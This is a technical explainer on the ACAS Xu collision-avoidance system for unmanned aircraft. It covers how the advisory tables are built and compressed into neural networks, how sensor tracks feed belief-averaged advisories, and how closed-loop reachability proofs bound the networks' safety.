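# Verifying ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks under sensor and state-estimation uncertainty

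## What is ACAS Xu, and which neural networks have been verified?

ACAS Xu (Airborne Collision Avoidance System Xu) is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It tracks nearby traffic, estimates whether another aircraft is about to come dangerously close and, if so, recommends a manoeuvre, called an advisory, to the remote pilot. The aircraft that carries the system is the ownship, and the aircraft it must avoid is the intruder. The advisories come from very large numeric tables. Researchers at Stanford University and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory compressed an early version of those tables into small neural networks, which are now one of the most common test cases for methods of proving mathematically how a neural network will behave. Most of the proofs assume that the networks receive the exact positions and velocities of both aircraft, although real sensors supply only estimates.

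A safety proof must rule out near mid-air collisions (NMACs), in which two aircraft are simultaneously less than 500 ft apart horizontally and less than 100 ft apart vertically. Engineers count NMACs instead of collisions so that they can simulate each aircraft as a point. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025), a review from Stanford and Lincoln Laboratory, cites an estimate that fewer than one in ten NMACs would be an actual collision.

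### From TCAS II to ACAS Xu

Airliners today carry TCAS II, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System. The United States began to require such equipment after two mid-air collisions, over San Diego in 1978 and over Cerritos, California, in 1986. TCAS II follows rules that engineers wrote by hand. It projects both aircraft forward in straight lines, compares a standard climb with a standard descent, and picks the direction that leaves more vertical distance. It then issues the mildest advisory in that direction that still leaves enough distance. It never recommends a turn. Katz and colleagues report an estimate that TCAS II cuts the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 when one aircraft has it, and about 62 when both have it and both pilots comply.

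TCAS II's rules are hard to change because a small adjustment to one can alter the alert rate and the collision risk in ways that are hard to predict. As traffic grew denser, TCAS II also produced more nuisance alerts. In the early 2010s the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began to support a successor family, ACAS X, which replaces the rules with optimised tables. ACAS Xa, the version for large crewed aircraft, uses the same set of vertical advisories as TCAS II.

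ACAS Xu serves aircraft that often cannot climb or descend as quickly, so its vertical advisories ask for lower rates. It also adds horizontal advisories, which tell the ownship to turn left or right at a given number of degrees per second, and it can issue either kind or both at once. Turns make coordination between two equipped aircraft harder. In a vertical conflict, one aircraft should go up and the other down, but two aircraft that meet head-on should both turn the same way, and an aircraft overtaking another should turn the opposite way from it. ACAS Xu needs a separate table for this coordination. It also differs from TCAS II in scope. According to GlobalSpec's catalogue text for the European version of the standard, ACAS Xu combines the warning to stay well clear of traffic and the collision-avoidance warning into a single event. NASA flew an early version on its unmanned aircraft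 Ikhana in 2014.

### How the tables come about

The designers of ACAS X specify what a good outcome is, and a computer works out which advisory best achieves it. They model an encounter as a Markov decision process, in which the states are the possible geometries of the encounter and the actions are the advisories. A transition model gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and the ownship's action. In this model, the intruder accelerates at random, with an average of zero, and the pilot responds after a random delay. A reward function assigns a large penalty to collision and smaller penalties to issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory.

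Dynamic programming solves the problem backwards from the moment of collision. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, give the rule that the computer applies over and over:

Q(s, a) ← R(s, a) + γ · Σ T(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′)

Here Q(s, a) is the score of advisory a in state s, R is the immediate reward, T is the probability of moving to state s′, and γ is a discount factor that makes the calculation converge. The sum runs over all next states s′ and the maximum over all next advisories a′. Starting from known scores for the states with no time left, the computer works backward one second at a time. For each advisory in each state, it averages the best scores of the possible next states, weighted by their probability, and adds the immediate reward. The finished table holds a score for every advisory in every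 state, and in flight the system looks up the advisory with the best score.

Such a table is optimal on average, under its own model of how aircraft and pilots behave, but it does not guarantee safety in every encounter. In a simplified example with three actions (climb, descend, do nothing), Katz and colleagues show a region where a collision is imminent and the optimal action is to do nothing, because neither manoeuvre can still prevent the collision and an alert would only add a penalty.

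### The early-prototype networks

The horizontal table is very large because it has seven dimensions. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) put the original at hundreds of gigabytes in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*. Removing grid points where the scores vary smoothly shrank it by a factor of 180, to 120 million states with five scores each, or a little over 2 GB. That was still too large for certified avionics, where the team estimated that anything under 120 MB would be small enough.

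They first trained a single network with about 600,000 parameters, which took up 2.4 MB. Minimising the squared error of the scores, the usual training method, worked poorly because the best and second-best advisories often have nearly equal scores, so a tiny numerical error can swap them. The team therefore penalised an error more heavily if it lowered the score of the best advisory or raised the score of another. The network then reproduced the table's turning advisories 90–94% of the time, compared with 72–74% under the usual method. Its advisory differed from the table's in 2.02% of all grid states.

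This network took 50 times as long as a table lookup. To make it faster, the team split the data by previous advisory (five possibilities) and by tau, the time left until vertical separation is lost (nine values: 0, 1, 5, 10, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 seconds). They trained one small network on each of the 45 combinations, producing the array now familiar from the verification literature. Only one network runs at each step, and the array is slightly faster than the table.

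In 10 million simulated encounters with sensor noise, 1.451 in 10,000 ended in a near mid-air collision (NMAC) with the final array of networks, compared with 1.472 with the table. If every encounter counts equally, the difference is about 21 encounters, too few to call the networks safer. Reversals, in which an advisory changes to the opposite direction, rose from 2.70% with the table to 3.14% with the networks. An earlier array did clearly worse than the table, at 1.846 NMACs per 10,000 encounters, before the team corrected how it prepared the training data.

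The networks that others have verified are similar to these but not identical. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett, Dill and colleagues, 2017) introduced a proof tool of the same name and applied it to 45 networks, each with six hidden layers of 50 neurons. The 2018 paper gives 45 neurons per layer, so the simulated NMAC rates do not apply exactly to the verified networks. Every hidden neuron is a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs zero for a negative input and passes a positive one on unchanged. A network of such neurons is made up of linear pieces, and tools like Reluplex exploit this.

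Each network takes five numbers. The ranges are those that Sheikhi and Bak (2023), in *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*, extracted from the scaling used in training:

| Input | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| ρ (range) | distance from ownship to intruder | 0 to 60,760 ft, about 10 nautical miles |
| θ (bearing) | direction of the intruder, measured counter-clockwise from the ownship's heading | −π to π radians |
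| ψ (relative heading) | the intruder's heading, measured from the ownship's | −π to π radians |
| v_own | speed of the ownship | 100 to 1,200 ft/s |
| v_int | speed of the intruder | 0 to 1,200 ft/s |

Each network outputs five scores, one for each advisory: clear of conflict, weak left and weak right (1.5 degrees a second), and strong left and strong right (3 degrees a second). In the networks that *Reluplex* examined, the advisory with the lowest score is chosen, while in the 2018 account it is the one with the highest. The previous advisory and tau determine which network runs, so they are not inputs to it. When both aircraft fly level at the same altitude, tau stays at zero and only five of the 45 networks are used. Many proofs cover only that case.

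### Which system a proof is about

The literature uses the name ACAS Xu for several different things. RTCA (2020), a US organisation that develops avionics standards with industry and regulators, defines the standardised system in DO-386, whose second volume sets out the algorithms. This system uses tables, so *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) treats the 45 networks as an alternative design for the controller.

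The FAA has only recently brought DO-386 into its equipment rules. In its March status report, the FAA (2026) matches it to Technical Standard Order C211a, which was signed on 26 February 2026 and sets the minimum performance for detect-and-avoid equipment. An advisory circular on ACAS Xu, which would tell manufacturers how to get an installation approved, was still in preparation. According to the June report from the FAA (2026), the standard for ACAS Xr, the rotorcraft version, was also still in preparation.

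The March list includes no neural version, finished or in preparation, and in October 2025 Katz and colleagues still described neural compression as a line of research. There is no sign that any regulator has approved a neural version. Part of the difficulty, according to Clavière and colleagues, is that developers following the aviation software standard DO-178C have to show that a program does exactly what its specification requires. A neural network's specification is usually a set of example points, which does not define the correct output between them, and training does not guarantee the correct output even at those points.

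The early-prototype networks approximate an early table, not the one in DO-386. The finding in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) therefore applies to the prototype, not the standardised system. A proof that a prototype network is safe would not certify the standardised system either.

VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS are further removed from the real systems than the prototype is. Julian and Kochenderfer built them as open-source stand-ins because parts of the ACAS X family were not public in 2019, and call them "notional examples" inspired by early versions of ACAS Xa and ACAS Xu. VerticalCAS has nine networks and nine climb or descend advisories, and assumes an intruder in level flight. HorizontalCAS has 40 networks and the same five turn advisories as the prototype, but it fixes the ownship's speed at 200 ft/s and the intruder's at 185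 ft/s, which leaves three inputs instead of five. All these networks have five hidden layers of 25 neurons, which makes them much easier to analyse than the prototype. A result about HorizontalCAS shows that a method works on this kind of problem, but does not establish how the prototype would behave at other speeds.

### Why one correct advisory is not enough

The first proofs about the prototype concerned single outputs. The researcher specifies a region of inputs and a condition on the scores, and the tool either proves that the condition holds everywhere in the region or finds a counterexample. Such a property is open-loop because it covers one run of one network and leaves out the motion of the aircraft. *Reluplex* lists ten of these properties. The fifth is that the network advises "strong right" if the intruder is near and approaches from the left. The tool proved it in a little over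 five hours.

The property's formal definition is much narrower than the sentence. It applies only to the network for tau = 0 and a previous advisory of clear of conflict. The intruder must be 250 to 400 ft away, 11 to 23 degrees to the left of the ownship's nose, and flying in almost exactly the opposite direction. But an NMAC begins at 500 ft, and tau = 0 means that vertical separation has already been lost, so an NMAC has already occurred in every encounter the property covers.

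The turn also helps little at that point, even though the advisory is correct. If two aircraft are 400 ft apart and each is flying at 400 ft/s, the highest speed the property allows, they pass each other in about half a second. In that time, a turn of 3 degrees a second moves the ownship less than 3 ft sideways.

The third property has a similar weakness. It requires the network to issue some turn advisory when an intruder is dead ahead and closing, at a distance of 1,500 to 1,800 ft, but both aircraft are flying so fast that they meet in under a second. Such checks can still expose faults. For the eighth property, Reluplex found an input where the network disagreed with the table, confirming a discrepancy the developers had already seen in simulation. Julian and Kochenderfer regard these properties as sanity checks that should hold but do not guarantee safety over time.

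Even if the fifth property applied at a useful distance, say 5,000 ft, proving it would not rule out an NMAC. After one second of "strong right", the previous advisory has changed, so a different network takes over, and the property does not constrain that network. It might advise a left turn that undoes the first manoeuvre, and the intruder might turn as well. Ruling out an NMAC requires closed-loop verification, in which the proof follows the cycle of state, advisory and aircraft motion, second by second, from every starting position it claims to cover.

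## How does ACAS Xu turn sensor reports into an advisory?

In flight, ACAS Xu has only sensor reports, which arrive at irregular times from different devices and contain different errors, whereas closed-loop proofs usually start from true states. The surveillance and tracking module (STM) uses these reports to estimate where each nearby aircraft is and how it is moving. The threat resolution module (TRM) uses that estimate to choose an advisory once a second. The neural networks that researchers have verified replace a single table inside the TRM.

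Much of the public detail about the STM concerns ACAS Xa, the version for large crewed aircraft. ACAS Xu has largely the same architecture, as Stroeve explains in *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems*, a study from the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre. *SESAR 2020 TS IRS for ACAS Xa* (Jošth Adamová, Kubalčík and Boyero Pérez, 2019) is a specification for the Xa tracker, written for SESAR, the European research programme on air traffic management. Some of the specification's numbers may be different in ACAS Xu.

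### Detecting the intruder

Suppose an intruder approaches from ahead, carrying both ADS-B and a transponder, a radio that replies automatically to interrogation signals. When the ownship interrogates the transponder, the reply contains the intruder's identity and altitude, and the delay gives the range. The bearing is harder to obtain because the system has to infer it from differences in the signal's amplitude and phase. Katz and colleagues point out that the resulting errors are correlated over time, so if one bearing is too far to the left, the next one probably is too. The altitude is also imprecise because the transponder reports it in steps of 25 or 100 ft.

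The same intruder also broadcasts its satellite-derived position and velocity by ADS-B. The ownship can receive this broadcast without interrogating the intruder, but ACAS X checks it against transponder replies before using it for collision avoidance. ACAS Xu can use a third source, an air-to-air radar on the ownship, which is most useful for detecting gliders, ultralights and other small aircraft that may have no transponder.

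### Filtering the reports into a track

The STM keeps a separate track for each source. A track is a running estimate of the intruder's position and velocity, with a measure of its uncertainty. A Kalman filter updates each track in two steps. The prediction step moves the last estimate forward at the estimated velocity and increases the uncertainty, because the intruder may have accelerated. The correction step then moves the predicted estimate part of the way towards the new measurement.

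The filter combines its prediction with the sensor's measurement, giving more weight to the more precise of the two. Suppose the filter predicts a range of 10,000 ft with a standard deviation of 100 ft, and a sensor with a standard deviation of 50 ft reports 10,100 ft. The filter gives the measurement a weight of 100² / (100² + 50²) = 0.8, so the new estimate is 10,080 ft, with a standard deviation of about 45 ft. The velocity estimate also changes, since an intruder that is further away than predicted is probably closing more slowly.

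The filter also estimates quantities that the sensors do not measure. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), which compares ACAS X with TCAS in simulated encounters, gives the example of the intruder's vertical rate, which the system has to estimate from a series of altitudes, adding a small error and some lag. The rate is harder to estimate when altitudes are reported in coarse steps. An aircraft that descends at 600 ft a minute and reports in 100 ft steps appears to fly level for ten seconds and then drop 100 ft at once. The developers of ACAS X changed the vertical tracker to account for these steps. According to *Optimized Airborne Collision Avoidance in Mixed Equipage Environments* (Asmar and Kochenderfer, 2013), this change can improve performance considerably for intruders that report in 100 ft steps.

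The Xa specification tracks vertical and horizontal motion separately. An ordinary Kalman filter is enough for vertical motion. For horizontal motion, transponder replies supply a range and a bearing, and no linear formula converts these into a position. The specification therefore runs two unscented Kalman filters in parallel, each of which passes a small set of representative points through the exact formulas. One is designed to cope with poor bearings and estimates the intruder's direction and sideways speed, while the other estimates its range and closing speed. The STM combines the two results in its report. It also checks whether each new measurement is an outlier by comparing its distance from the prediction with the uncertainty of the track.

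### Matching the tracks and choosing a source

The intruder in this example now has two tracks, one from transponder replies and one from ADS-B. The STM has to work out that they belong to the same aircraft. It uses the aircraft's identification if both tracks contain one, and otherwise the distance between the tracks. The STM may mistakenly treat one aircraft as two or merge two aircraft into one. The Xa specification requires a check for both mistakes before each report.

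The STM then selects one of the matched tracks. In the Xa specification, ADS-B has priority if its data meet a minimum quality and its track agrees with a recent history of ranges, bearings and altitudes from transponder replies. Otherwise, the STM uses the transponder track. ACAS X was originally meant to combine the sources into one best estimate, but Jošth Adamová and colleagues note that the implementation selects between them. Because the two tracks have different errors, a change of source can make the estimate jump from one second to the next, even if the intruder is flying straight.

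The specification also limits the accuracy that the tracker assumes for ADS-B positions. Each aircraft broadcasts a category for the accuracy of its position, and higher categories mean greater accuracy. The tracker treats any category above 7 as category 7. The developers introduced this limit to prevent the ADS-B tracker from becoming overconfident.

Measurements arrive at different times, but the TRM needs all estimates for the same moment. The STM therefore extrapolates each track to a common reference time, which engineers call coasting. It deletes any track that has gone too long without a new measurement, then sends its report to the TRM once a second. *ACAS Xu Processor Data Handler Manager* (Jovic, 2019) describes a NASA simulation of ACAS Xu designed to use the same rate.

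### What the TRM receives

TCAS II bases its decisions on a single estimate of the most likely state. In ACAS X, the STM passes on a belief, which is a set of possible states with a weight for each. The Xa specification calls for nine weighted samples of the intruder's horizontal position and velocity relative to the ownship, and five of its relative altitude and vertical rate. These numbers match the usual pattern for an unscented filter, which has one sample at the mean and two more for each dimension, one on either side of the mean. The horizontal state has four dimensions and the vertical state has two. The samples lie further apart when the track is more uncertain.

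The TRM cannot look these samples up directly because its tables use other variables, so it first converts positions and velocities into those variables. One of them is tau, the time left until the aircraft lose separation in the other dimension. In the vertical logic that Asmar and Kochenderfer describe, the TRM builds a new set of weighted samples, each containing a time to potential collision, a relative altitude, the vertical rates of both aircraft and the state of the pilot's response to any current advisory. Under the Xa specification, the TRM calculates a probability for each whole-second value of tau from 0 to 41.

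### Weighing each advisory over the samples

The TRM scores each advisory by averaging over the belief:

Q(b, a) = Σ wᵢ · Q(sᵢ, a)

Here b is the belief, sᵢ is one of its samples, wᵢ is that sample's weight, and Q(sᵢ, a) is the table's score for advisory a in state sᵢ. The TRM then selects the advisory with the best average score. Julian and colleagues, who include a member of Lincoln Laboratory, state this rule for ACAS Xu itself, with samples from an unscented Kalman filter. Katz and colleagues describe the same procedure for the ACAS X family.

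To score a sample that falls between grid points, the early horizontal table for ACAS Xu used the nearest point, whereas Katz and colleagues describe interpolating between neighbouring points. A neural network computes a score for any state, so it needs neither method.

A small example shows what averaging does, using invented scores where higher is better. Suppose the belief has only two samples. In the first, with weight 0.6, the intruder will pass at a safe distance. In the second, with weight 0.4, it is on a collision course.

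| Advisory | Intruder passes safely (0.6) | Collision course (0.4) | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear of conflict | 0 | −50 | −20 |
| Weak right | −4 | −12 | −7.2 |
| Strong right | −10 | −5 | −8 |

A system that used only the most likely state would choose "clear of conflict", and the ownship would continue on its course. The averaging rule chooses "weak right" because a 40% chance of a collision outweighs the drawback of a possibly unnecessary turn. "Weak right" is not the best advisory in either state, but it is best on average because it causes little disruption if the intruder is harmless and still helps if it is not.

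The result also depends on the weights. With the scores in the table, "clear of conflict" is best until the weight of the collision course reaches about 0.095. "Weak right" is best from there up to about 0.46, and "strong right" is best above that. If the tracker gave the collision course a weight of 0.05 when the real probability was 0.4, the TRM would issue no turn. So the estimate of uncertainty affects safety as much as the estimate of position, which is a good reason to limit how much the tracker relies on ADS-B.

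### The gap between the deployed interface and the verified one

The closed-loop studies of the prototype networks, such as Bak and Tran's, give the network a single state at each step and select the advisory with the best score, so they do not analyse the tracker or the averaging. In the example, such a study could examine both possible states and correctly find "clear of conflict" in one and "strong right" in the other. It would not find "weak right", the advisory the ownship would follow.

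The gap matters near the boundaries between advisories, where the samples fall on both sides. If one advisory has the best score at every sample, it also has the best average, whatever the weights are, because each term in its sum is at least as large as the matching term for any other advisory. A proof that a network gives the same advisory throughout a region of states therefore remains valid under averaging, provided that all the samples lie in that region.

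An analysis that allows for some error in the single state can still miss the advisory that ACAS Xu selects. Such an analysis covers every advisory that is best at some state within the allowed error. But as the example shows, averaging can select an advisory that is best at none of the samples, and the analysis omits that advisory unless it is best at some other state within the allowed error.

Only one of the 45 prototype networks runs for a single state. But if the samples in a belief have different values of tau, the average combines scores from several networks, so a proof about one network covers only part of the calculation.

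Julian and colleagues designed the prototype networks with averaging in mind. For a single state, a network would only need to learn which advisory is best, and there is a standard training method for that. They did not use that method because the averaging rule uses the score of each advisory.

In a more recent proposal, *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) store the table as a graph of yes/no questions about the bits that encode a state. Unlike a neural network, the graph reproduces the table's advisory exactly at every grid point, which makes exact verification of the decision logic possible. However, it contains only the final advisory for each state, not the scores. This is enough for ACAS Xu as Boniol and colleagues describe it, a system that takes one state and looks up the nearest grid point. The equivalence they establish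 does not extend to a TRM that uses weighted samples, because that TRM needs the scores to average over a belief.

### What averaging does and does not account for

ACAS X handles uncertainty about what both aircraft will do next when a computer optimises the table, and uncertainty about where they are now when the TRM looks up the scores. Combining a table for known states with a belief about the current state at look-up is called QMDP. It weighs present uncertainty in proportion to what is at stake, as the two-sample example shows.

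QMDP does not account for uncertainty that lasts, because the dynamic programming rule behind the table picks the best next advisory separately for each possible next state. Every score in the table is therefore calculated as if the exact state will be available from the next second onwards.

This assumption can make waiting look better than it is. Suppose the ownship should turn left in one possible state and right in another, and both are equally likely. A correct turn scores −1 and a wrong one −60, so either turn averages −30.5. Waiting for a second scores −2 in both states, because the table is computed as if the correct turn will be known by then. The TRM therefore waits, which is sensible if the next measurements show which turn is correct. If they do not, the same comparison makes the TRM wait again a second later, when there is less time left to manoeuvre.

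For the same reason, the scores don't account for the benefit of a manoeuvre that would improve the estimate, such as a turn that brings the intruder into the radar's field of view. Some methods plan with beliefs instead of known states. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Using Monte Carlo Real-Time Belief Space Search* (Wolf, 2009), a master's thesis, presents an algorithm that searches possible beliefs during the encounter. Averaging over a finished table requires far less computation in flight, and Katz and colleagues describe its computing needs as minimal.

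Averaging over the belief has two other limits. First, the average includes only the errors that the tracker models. If the STM has merged two aircraft into one track, the samples may all be far from both aircraft. Second, like the table, the average gives no worst-case guarantee. In the example, the TRM would issue no turn even though a collision course has a weight of 0.09, because the expected cost of turning would be slightly higher.

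Designers can compensate for some of this by adjusting the costs and simulating the result. Asmar and Kochenderfer tuned the costs for their vertical logic over several rounds and tested the logic with the standard sensor noise for TCAS. These simulations measure how the tracker, the averaging and the table perform together, but only for the encounters and errors they include.

### Separate horizontal and vertical logic

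ACAS Xu uses two independent decision models, one for climbs and descents and one for turns, instead of one table for manoeuvres in three dimensions. Stroeve explains that the developers considered the combined problem intractable because it has too many states, so they split it. EUROCAE's *Minimum Operational Performance Standards for Airborne Collision Avoidance System Xu* (2020), the European edition of the standard, also divides the TRM into two modules.

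Each model describes its own dimension in detail and reduces the other to a single number, tau. The horizontal logic uses the same variables as the prototype networks. The vertical logic uses the relative altitude, the vertical rates of both aircraft, the previous advisory and tau, which in this case is the time until horizontal separation is lost.

Stroeve notes that, because of this simplification, the combined advice is not optimal in three dimensions. ACAS Xu can issue a turn and a climb at the same time, although neither model was optimised for the other's manoeuvre. The prototype networks replace only the horizontal score table. A proof about them does not cover a simultaneous climb or descent, which would change tau and so could change which network runs next.

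### Costs added after the look-up

Before choosing an advisory, the TRM adds online costs to the averaged scores. These are penalties that it calculates during the encounter. Some depend on the recent past, such as how long the current advisory has been active. Including that information in the table would have meant adding variables to every state, which would have made the table larger.

Asmar and Kochenderfer list the online costs in the vertical logic of 2013, on a scale where a near mid-air collision costs 1. Later versions may use other values, but the list shows what such costs are for:

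| Online cost | When it applies | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Low altitude | any advisory, once the aircraft descends below 900 ft and until it climbs above 1,100 ft | infinite |
| New track | any advisory in the first 3 seconds of a track, while the tracker settles | infinite |
| Reversal | a switch to the opposite direction within 10 seconds of an advisory | 0.05 |
| Restart | a new advisory within 10 seconds of the end of the last one | 0.05 |
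| Coordination | an advisory that conflicts with the message from an aircraft that has priority | infinite |

An infinite online cost rules out an advisory regardless of its score in the table. The finite online costs are also large compared with those used to build the table, which are 0.008 for a reversal and 0.0025 for an alert. For example, the online cost of an early reversal is about six times the reversal cost already included in its score.

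If the STM loses an intruder and starts a new track, a rule like the new-track cost blocks every advisory against that intruder for three seconds. A closed-loop study that passes the state directly to the network has no tracks, so it omits this delay.

Two equipped aircraft also coordinate through online costs. The aircraft with the lower transponder address chooses its advisory first, then sends the other a restriction, such as "Do Not Turn Right". For turns, the sender takes this restriction from ACAS Xu's coordination table. The receiver adds a large cost to every advisory that would violate it. In the two-sample example, "Do Not Turn Right" would rule out both "weak right" and "strong right", whatever their averages.

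If there are several intruders, ACAS X calculates each advisory's expected score separately for each intruder. It then takes the worst score for each advisory and selects the advisory whose worst score is best. A second intruder on the other side of the ownship can therefore change the advisory even when the estimate of the first intruder stays the same.

ACAS Xu also gives the remote pilot guidance on staying well clear of traffic, before a collision becomes an immediate risk. Stroeve reports that this guidance uses rollout, a method that starts from a simple rule and improves it, using the collision-avoidance tables to estimate how the risk would increase. Unlike dynamic programming, rollout does not guarantee the best solution.

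The averaging rule accurately describes the look-up, but it does not determine the final advisory by itself. Online costs, coordination messages and other intruders can all change the advisory, and the well-clear guidance adds another calculation based on the same tables.

### The size of the published algorithms

The published description of the ACAS Xu algorithms is 764 pages long. Stroeve counts 582 algorithms in it, written in the programming language Julia, compared with 362 on 489 pages for ACAS Xa. The tables are separate files of about 5 GB, compared with 80 MB for ACAS Xa.

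The standard omits the decision models, reward functions and rollout method that the developers used to produce the tables and the guidance. A manufacturer can implement the system without them, but a researcher would need them to check whether the tables are optimal or how they would change under another model of intruder behaviour.

If neural networks replaced the horizontal score table, the trackers, track matching, source selection, sample conversion, vertical logic and online costs would still be conventional software. An error in any of them could change the advisory even if the networks behaved exactly as proved.

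## How does a closed-loop proof work when the state is known exactly?

Positions and speeds vary continuously, so a proof cannot cover encounters one at a time. Julian and Kochenderfer instead divide the possible states into small cells and follow all the states in a cell together. They applied the method to VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS, their simplified research systems. In their main proofs, the network receives the exact state once a second, with no tracker and no averaging over a belief.

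### From cells to a proof

Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers*, give a general form of the algorithm that works for any neural network controller. For collision avoidance, it has four steps:

1. Divide the state space into cells, and mark every cell that contains an NMAC as unsafe.
2. For each cell, use a network verifier to list every advisory that the network could give somewhere in the cell.
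3. Begin with the cells in which an encounter can start. For each of these cells and each advisory on its list, calculate the region that the aircraft could be in one second later. Every cell that overlaps this region goes into the next set.
4. Repeat step 3 until the set contains an unsafe cell or stops changing.

To find out whether "descend" belongs on a cell's list, the verifier searches for a point in the cell where "descend" scores higher than every other advisory. If it proves no such point exists, the network can't advise "descend" anywhere in the cell. ReluVal, the verifier used for the main results, calculates upper and lower bounds on the scores across a cell and splits the cell into smaller pieces if the bounds are too loose to decide.

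Testing a few points in each cell can miss an advisory that occurs only in a corner, though it would be simpler. Julian and Kochenderfer compared sampling with two verification tools, ReluVal and Reluplex, on the mountain car, a standard problem in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. Sampling 100 random points in each of 341,523 cells missed one action in one cell. ReluVal found every action in 73 seconds, while Reluplex needed about 16 hours.

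The algorithm analyses the network (step 2) separately from the aircraft's motion (step 3), so it can use any network verifier. Tools that analyse both together have had more trouble with this problem. *Reachability Analysis Using Hybrid Zonotopes and Functional Decomposition*, a 2023 paper with its own method for VerticalCAS, reports that three established tools (CORA, JuliaReach and POLAR) did not support reachability analysis of the closed loop.

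For VerticalCAS, the starting set contains every cell at the largest value of tau, 40 seconds. An intruder can also appear later, for example from far above when only 15 seconds remain before horizontal separation is lost. To cover these cases, the algorithm adds the cells at the top and bottom of the altitude range at every step.

Tau falls by one each second and then stays at zero. The calculation has to continue after that, because an intruder could fly alongside the ownship indefinitely. Once tau is zero, the same set of cells always leads to the same next set. If a step leaves the set unchanged, the set will never change again, and the proof covers all future time. The set could cycle without settling, but it settled in all of Julian and Kochenderfer's collision-avoidance experiments.

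### Why a failed proof is inconclusive

The algorithm overestimates the set of reachable states in three ways. It assumes that every advisory on a cell's list can occur at every point in the cell. It replaces the region reached after one second with all the cells that the region overlaps. For turns, where the equations of motion are nonlinear, it also replaces the region itself with a larger box.

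Because of this rounding, the calculated set can include states that no real encounter would reach, but it always includes every state that a real encounter could reach. So if the set contains no NMAC and both aircraft move within the assumed limits, the real system cannot reach one. If the set contains an NMAC, it may be possible in a real encounter or may come only from the rounding.

Rounding errors also build up. Suppose an intruder at the near edge of its cell could come 1 ft closer in one second. The algorithm adds the whole next cell to the set, so a second later the intruder may start from the near edge of that one. If the cells are 20 ft wide, the algorithm has counted 1 ft of real movement as 20 ft. A cell that can reach itself causes a related problem, because once it is in the set it never leaves.

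The mountain car example gives some idea of the effect. The algorithm guaranteed that the car would reach its goal as long as disturbances stayed within a quarter of its full control input. The car still reached the goal when disturbances were twice that large, in 10,000 simulations with the worst disturbance at every step. Julian and Kochenderfer attribute part of the gap between the guarantee and the simulations to rounding.

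Smaller cells reduce the error, but each additional input multiplies the number of cells. Both collision-avoidance proofs therefore use small cells mainly where the aircraft are close together or could soon be. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) automates this choice. Its program starts with one cell covering the whole input space and splits a cell only if it allows more than one advisory and is still above a minimum size. For VerticalCAS networks that also take the intruder's vertical rate as an input, the program took about 11 minutes, compared with an estimated 4.4 hours for a uniform grid of the smallest cells.

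### One second of a vertical encounter

For example, a cell might cover states in which the intruder is 200 to 220 ft above the ownship and the ownship is climbing at 0 to 2 ft/s. These numbers are invented, but the cell is close to the average size in the VerticalCAS proof. The verifier might find only one possible advisory for this cell, to descend at 1,500 ft a minute or more.

The proof assumes that the pilot responds to this advisory by accelerating downwards at 12.2 ft/s², plus or minus a margin δ. If δ is 1 ft/s², the ownship's acceleration a lies between −13.2 and −11.2 ft/s². The intruder flies level. After one second, the new relative altitude h′ and the ownship's new vertical rate v′ are:

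h′ = h − v − a/2

v′ = v + a

The extremes follow from the edges of the cell:

- The smallest relative altitude is 200 − 2 + 5.6 = 203.6 ft.
- The largest relative altitude is 220 − 0 + 6.6 = 226.6 ft.
- The vertical rate lies between 0 − 13.2 = −13.2 ft/s and 2 − 11.2 = −9.2 ft/s.

These limits form a rectangle that is slightly too large because it combines extremes that cannot occur together. A relative altitude of 203.6 ft requires the gentlest response, while a vertical rate of −13.2 ft/s requires the hardest. Julian and Kochenderfer remove such corners by also limiting the sum 2h′ + v′. The acceleration cancels out of this sum, leaving 2h − v, which lies between 398 and 440 in this cell. The sum at the impossible corner is 394, below that range, so the algorithm can discard the corner.

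The remaining region overlaps six cells of a grid of equal cells, two in altitude by three in vertical rate. Together, the six cover almost three times the region's area. All six go into the next set, with tau one second lower and "descend" as the previous advisory. The network for that advisory then determines what can happen next.

If the verifier had also found "clear of conflict" in the original cell, the algorithm would have repeated the calculation with accelerations from −4 to 4 ft/s². The relative altitude could then be anywhere from 196 to 222 ft, so this one extra advisory would allow the aircraft to come closer together instead of moving apart.

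### The VerticalCAS proof

The full proof covers relative altitudes of up to 3,000 ft in either direction and vertical rates of up to 2,500 ft a minute, using a grid of 653,600 cells. Checking nine advisories in nine networks took ReluVal 52.5 million queries and 5.54 CPU-hours. For an earlier VerticalCAS proof with slightly smaller networks, Julian and Kochenderfer had used Reluplex, which took 175 CPU-hours for 32.8 million queries, or about 50 times as long per query.

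With δ at zero, the pilot responds to every climb or descend advisory with exactly the average acceleration assumed in the design of the table. Julian and Kochenderfer then raised δ in steps of 1 ft/s² until the proof failed:

| δ (ft/s²) | Smallest vertical separation when tau reaches 0 (ft) | Smallest separation once the set stops changing (ft) | Proved safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 390 | 530 | yes |
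| 1 | 375 | 530 | yes |
| 2 | 215 | 510 | yes |
| 3 | 200 | 510 | yes |
| 4 | 113 | 420 | yes |
| 5 | 101 | 420 | yes |
| 6 | 12 | – | no |

At 5 ft/s², the aircraft clear the 100 ft limit by 1 ft. The failure at 6 ft/s² does not prove that a pilot with that much freedom could get into an NMAC, because the 12 ft may be partly due to rounding. The limit also depends on the networks and the grid. The earlier proof failed when the pilot could accelerate at up to half of gravity (16.1 ft/s²), but this one holds at accelerations slightly above that.

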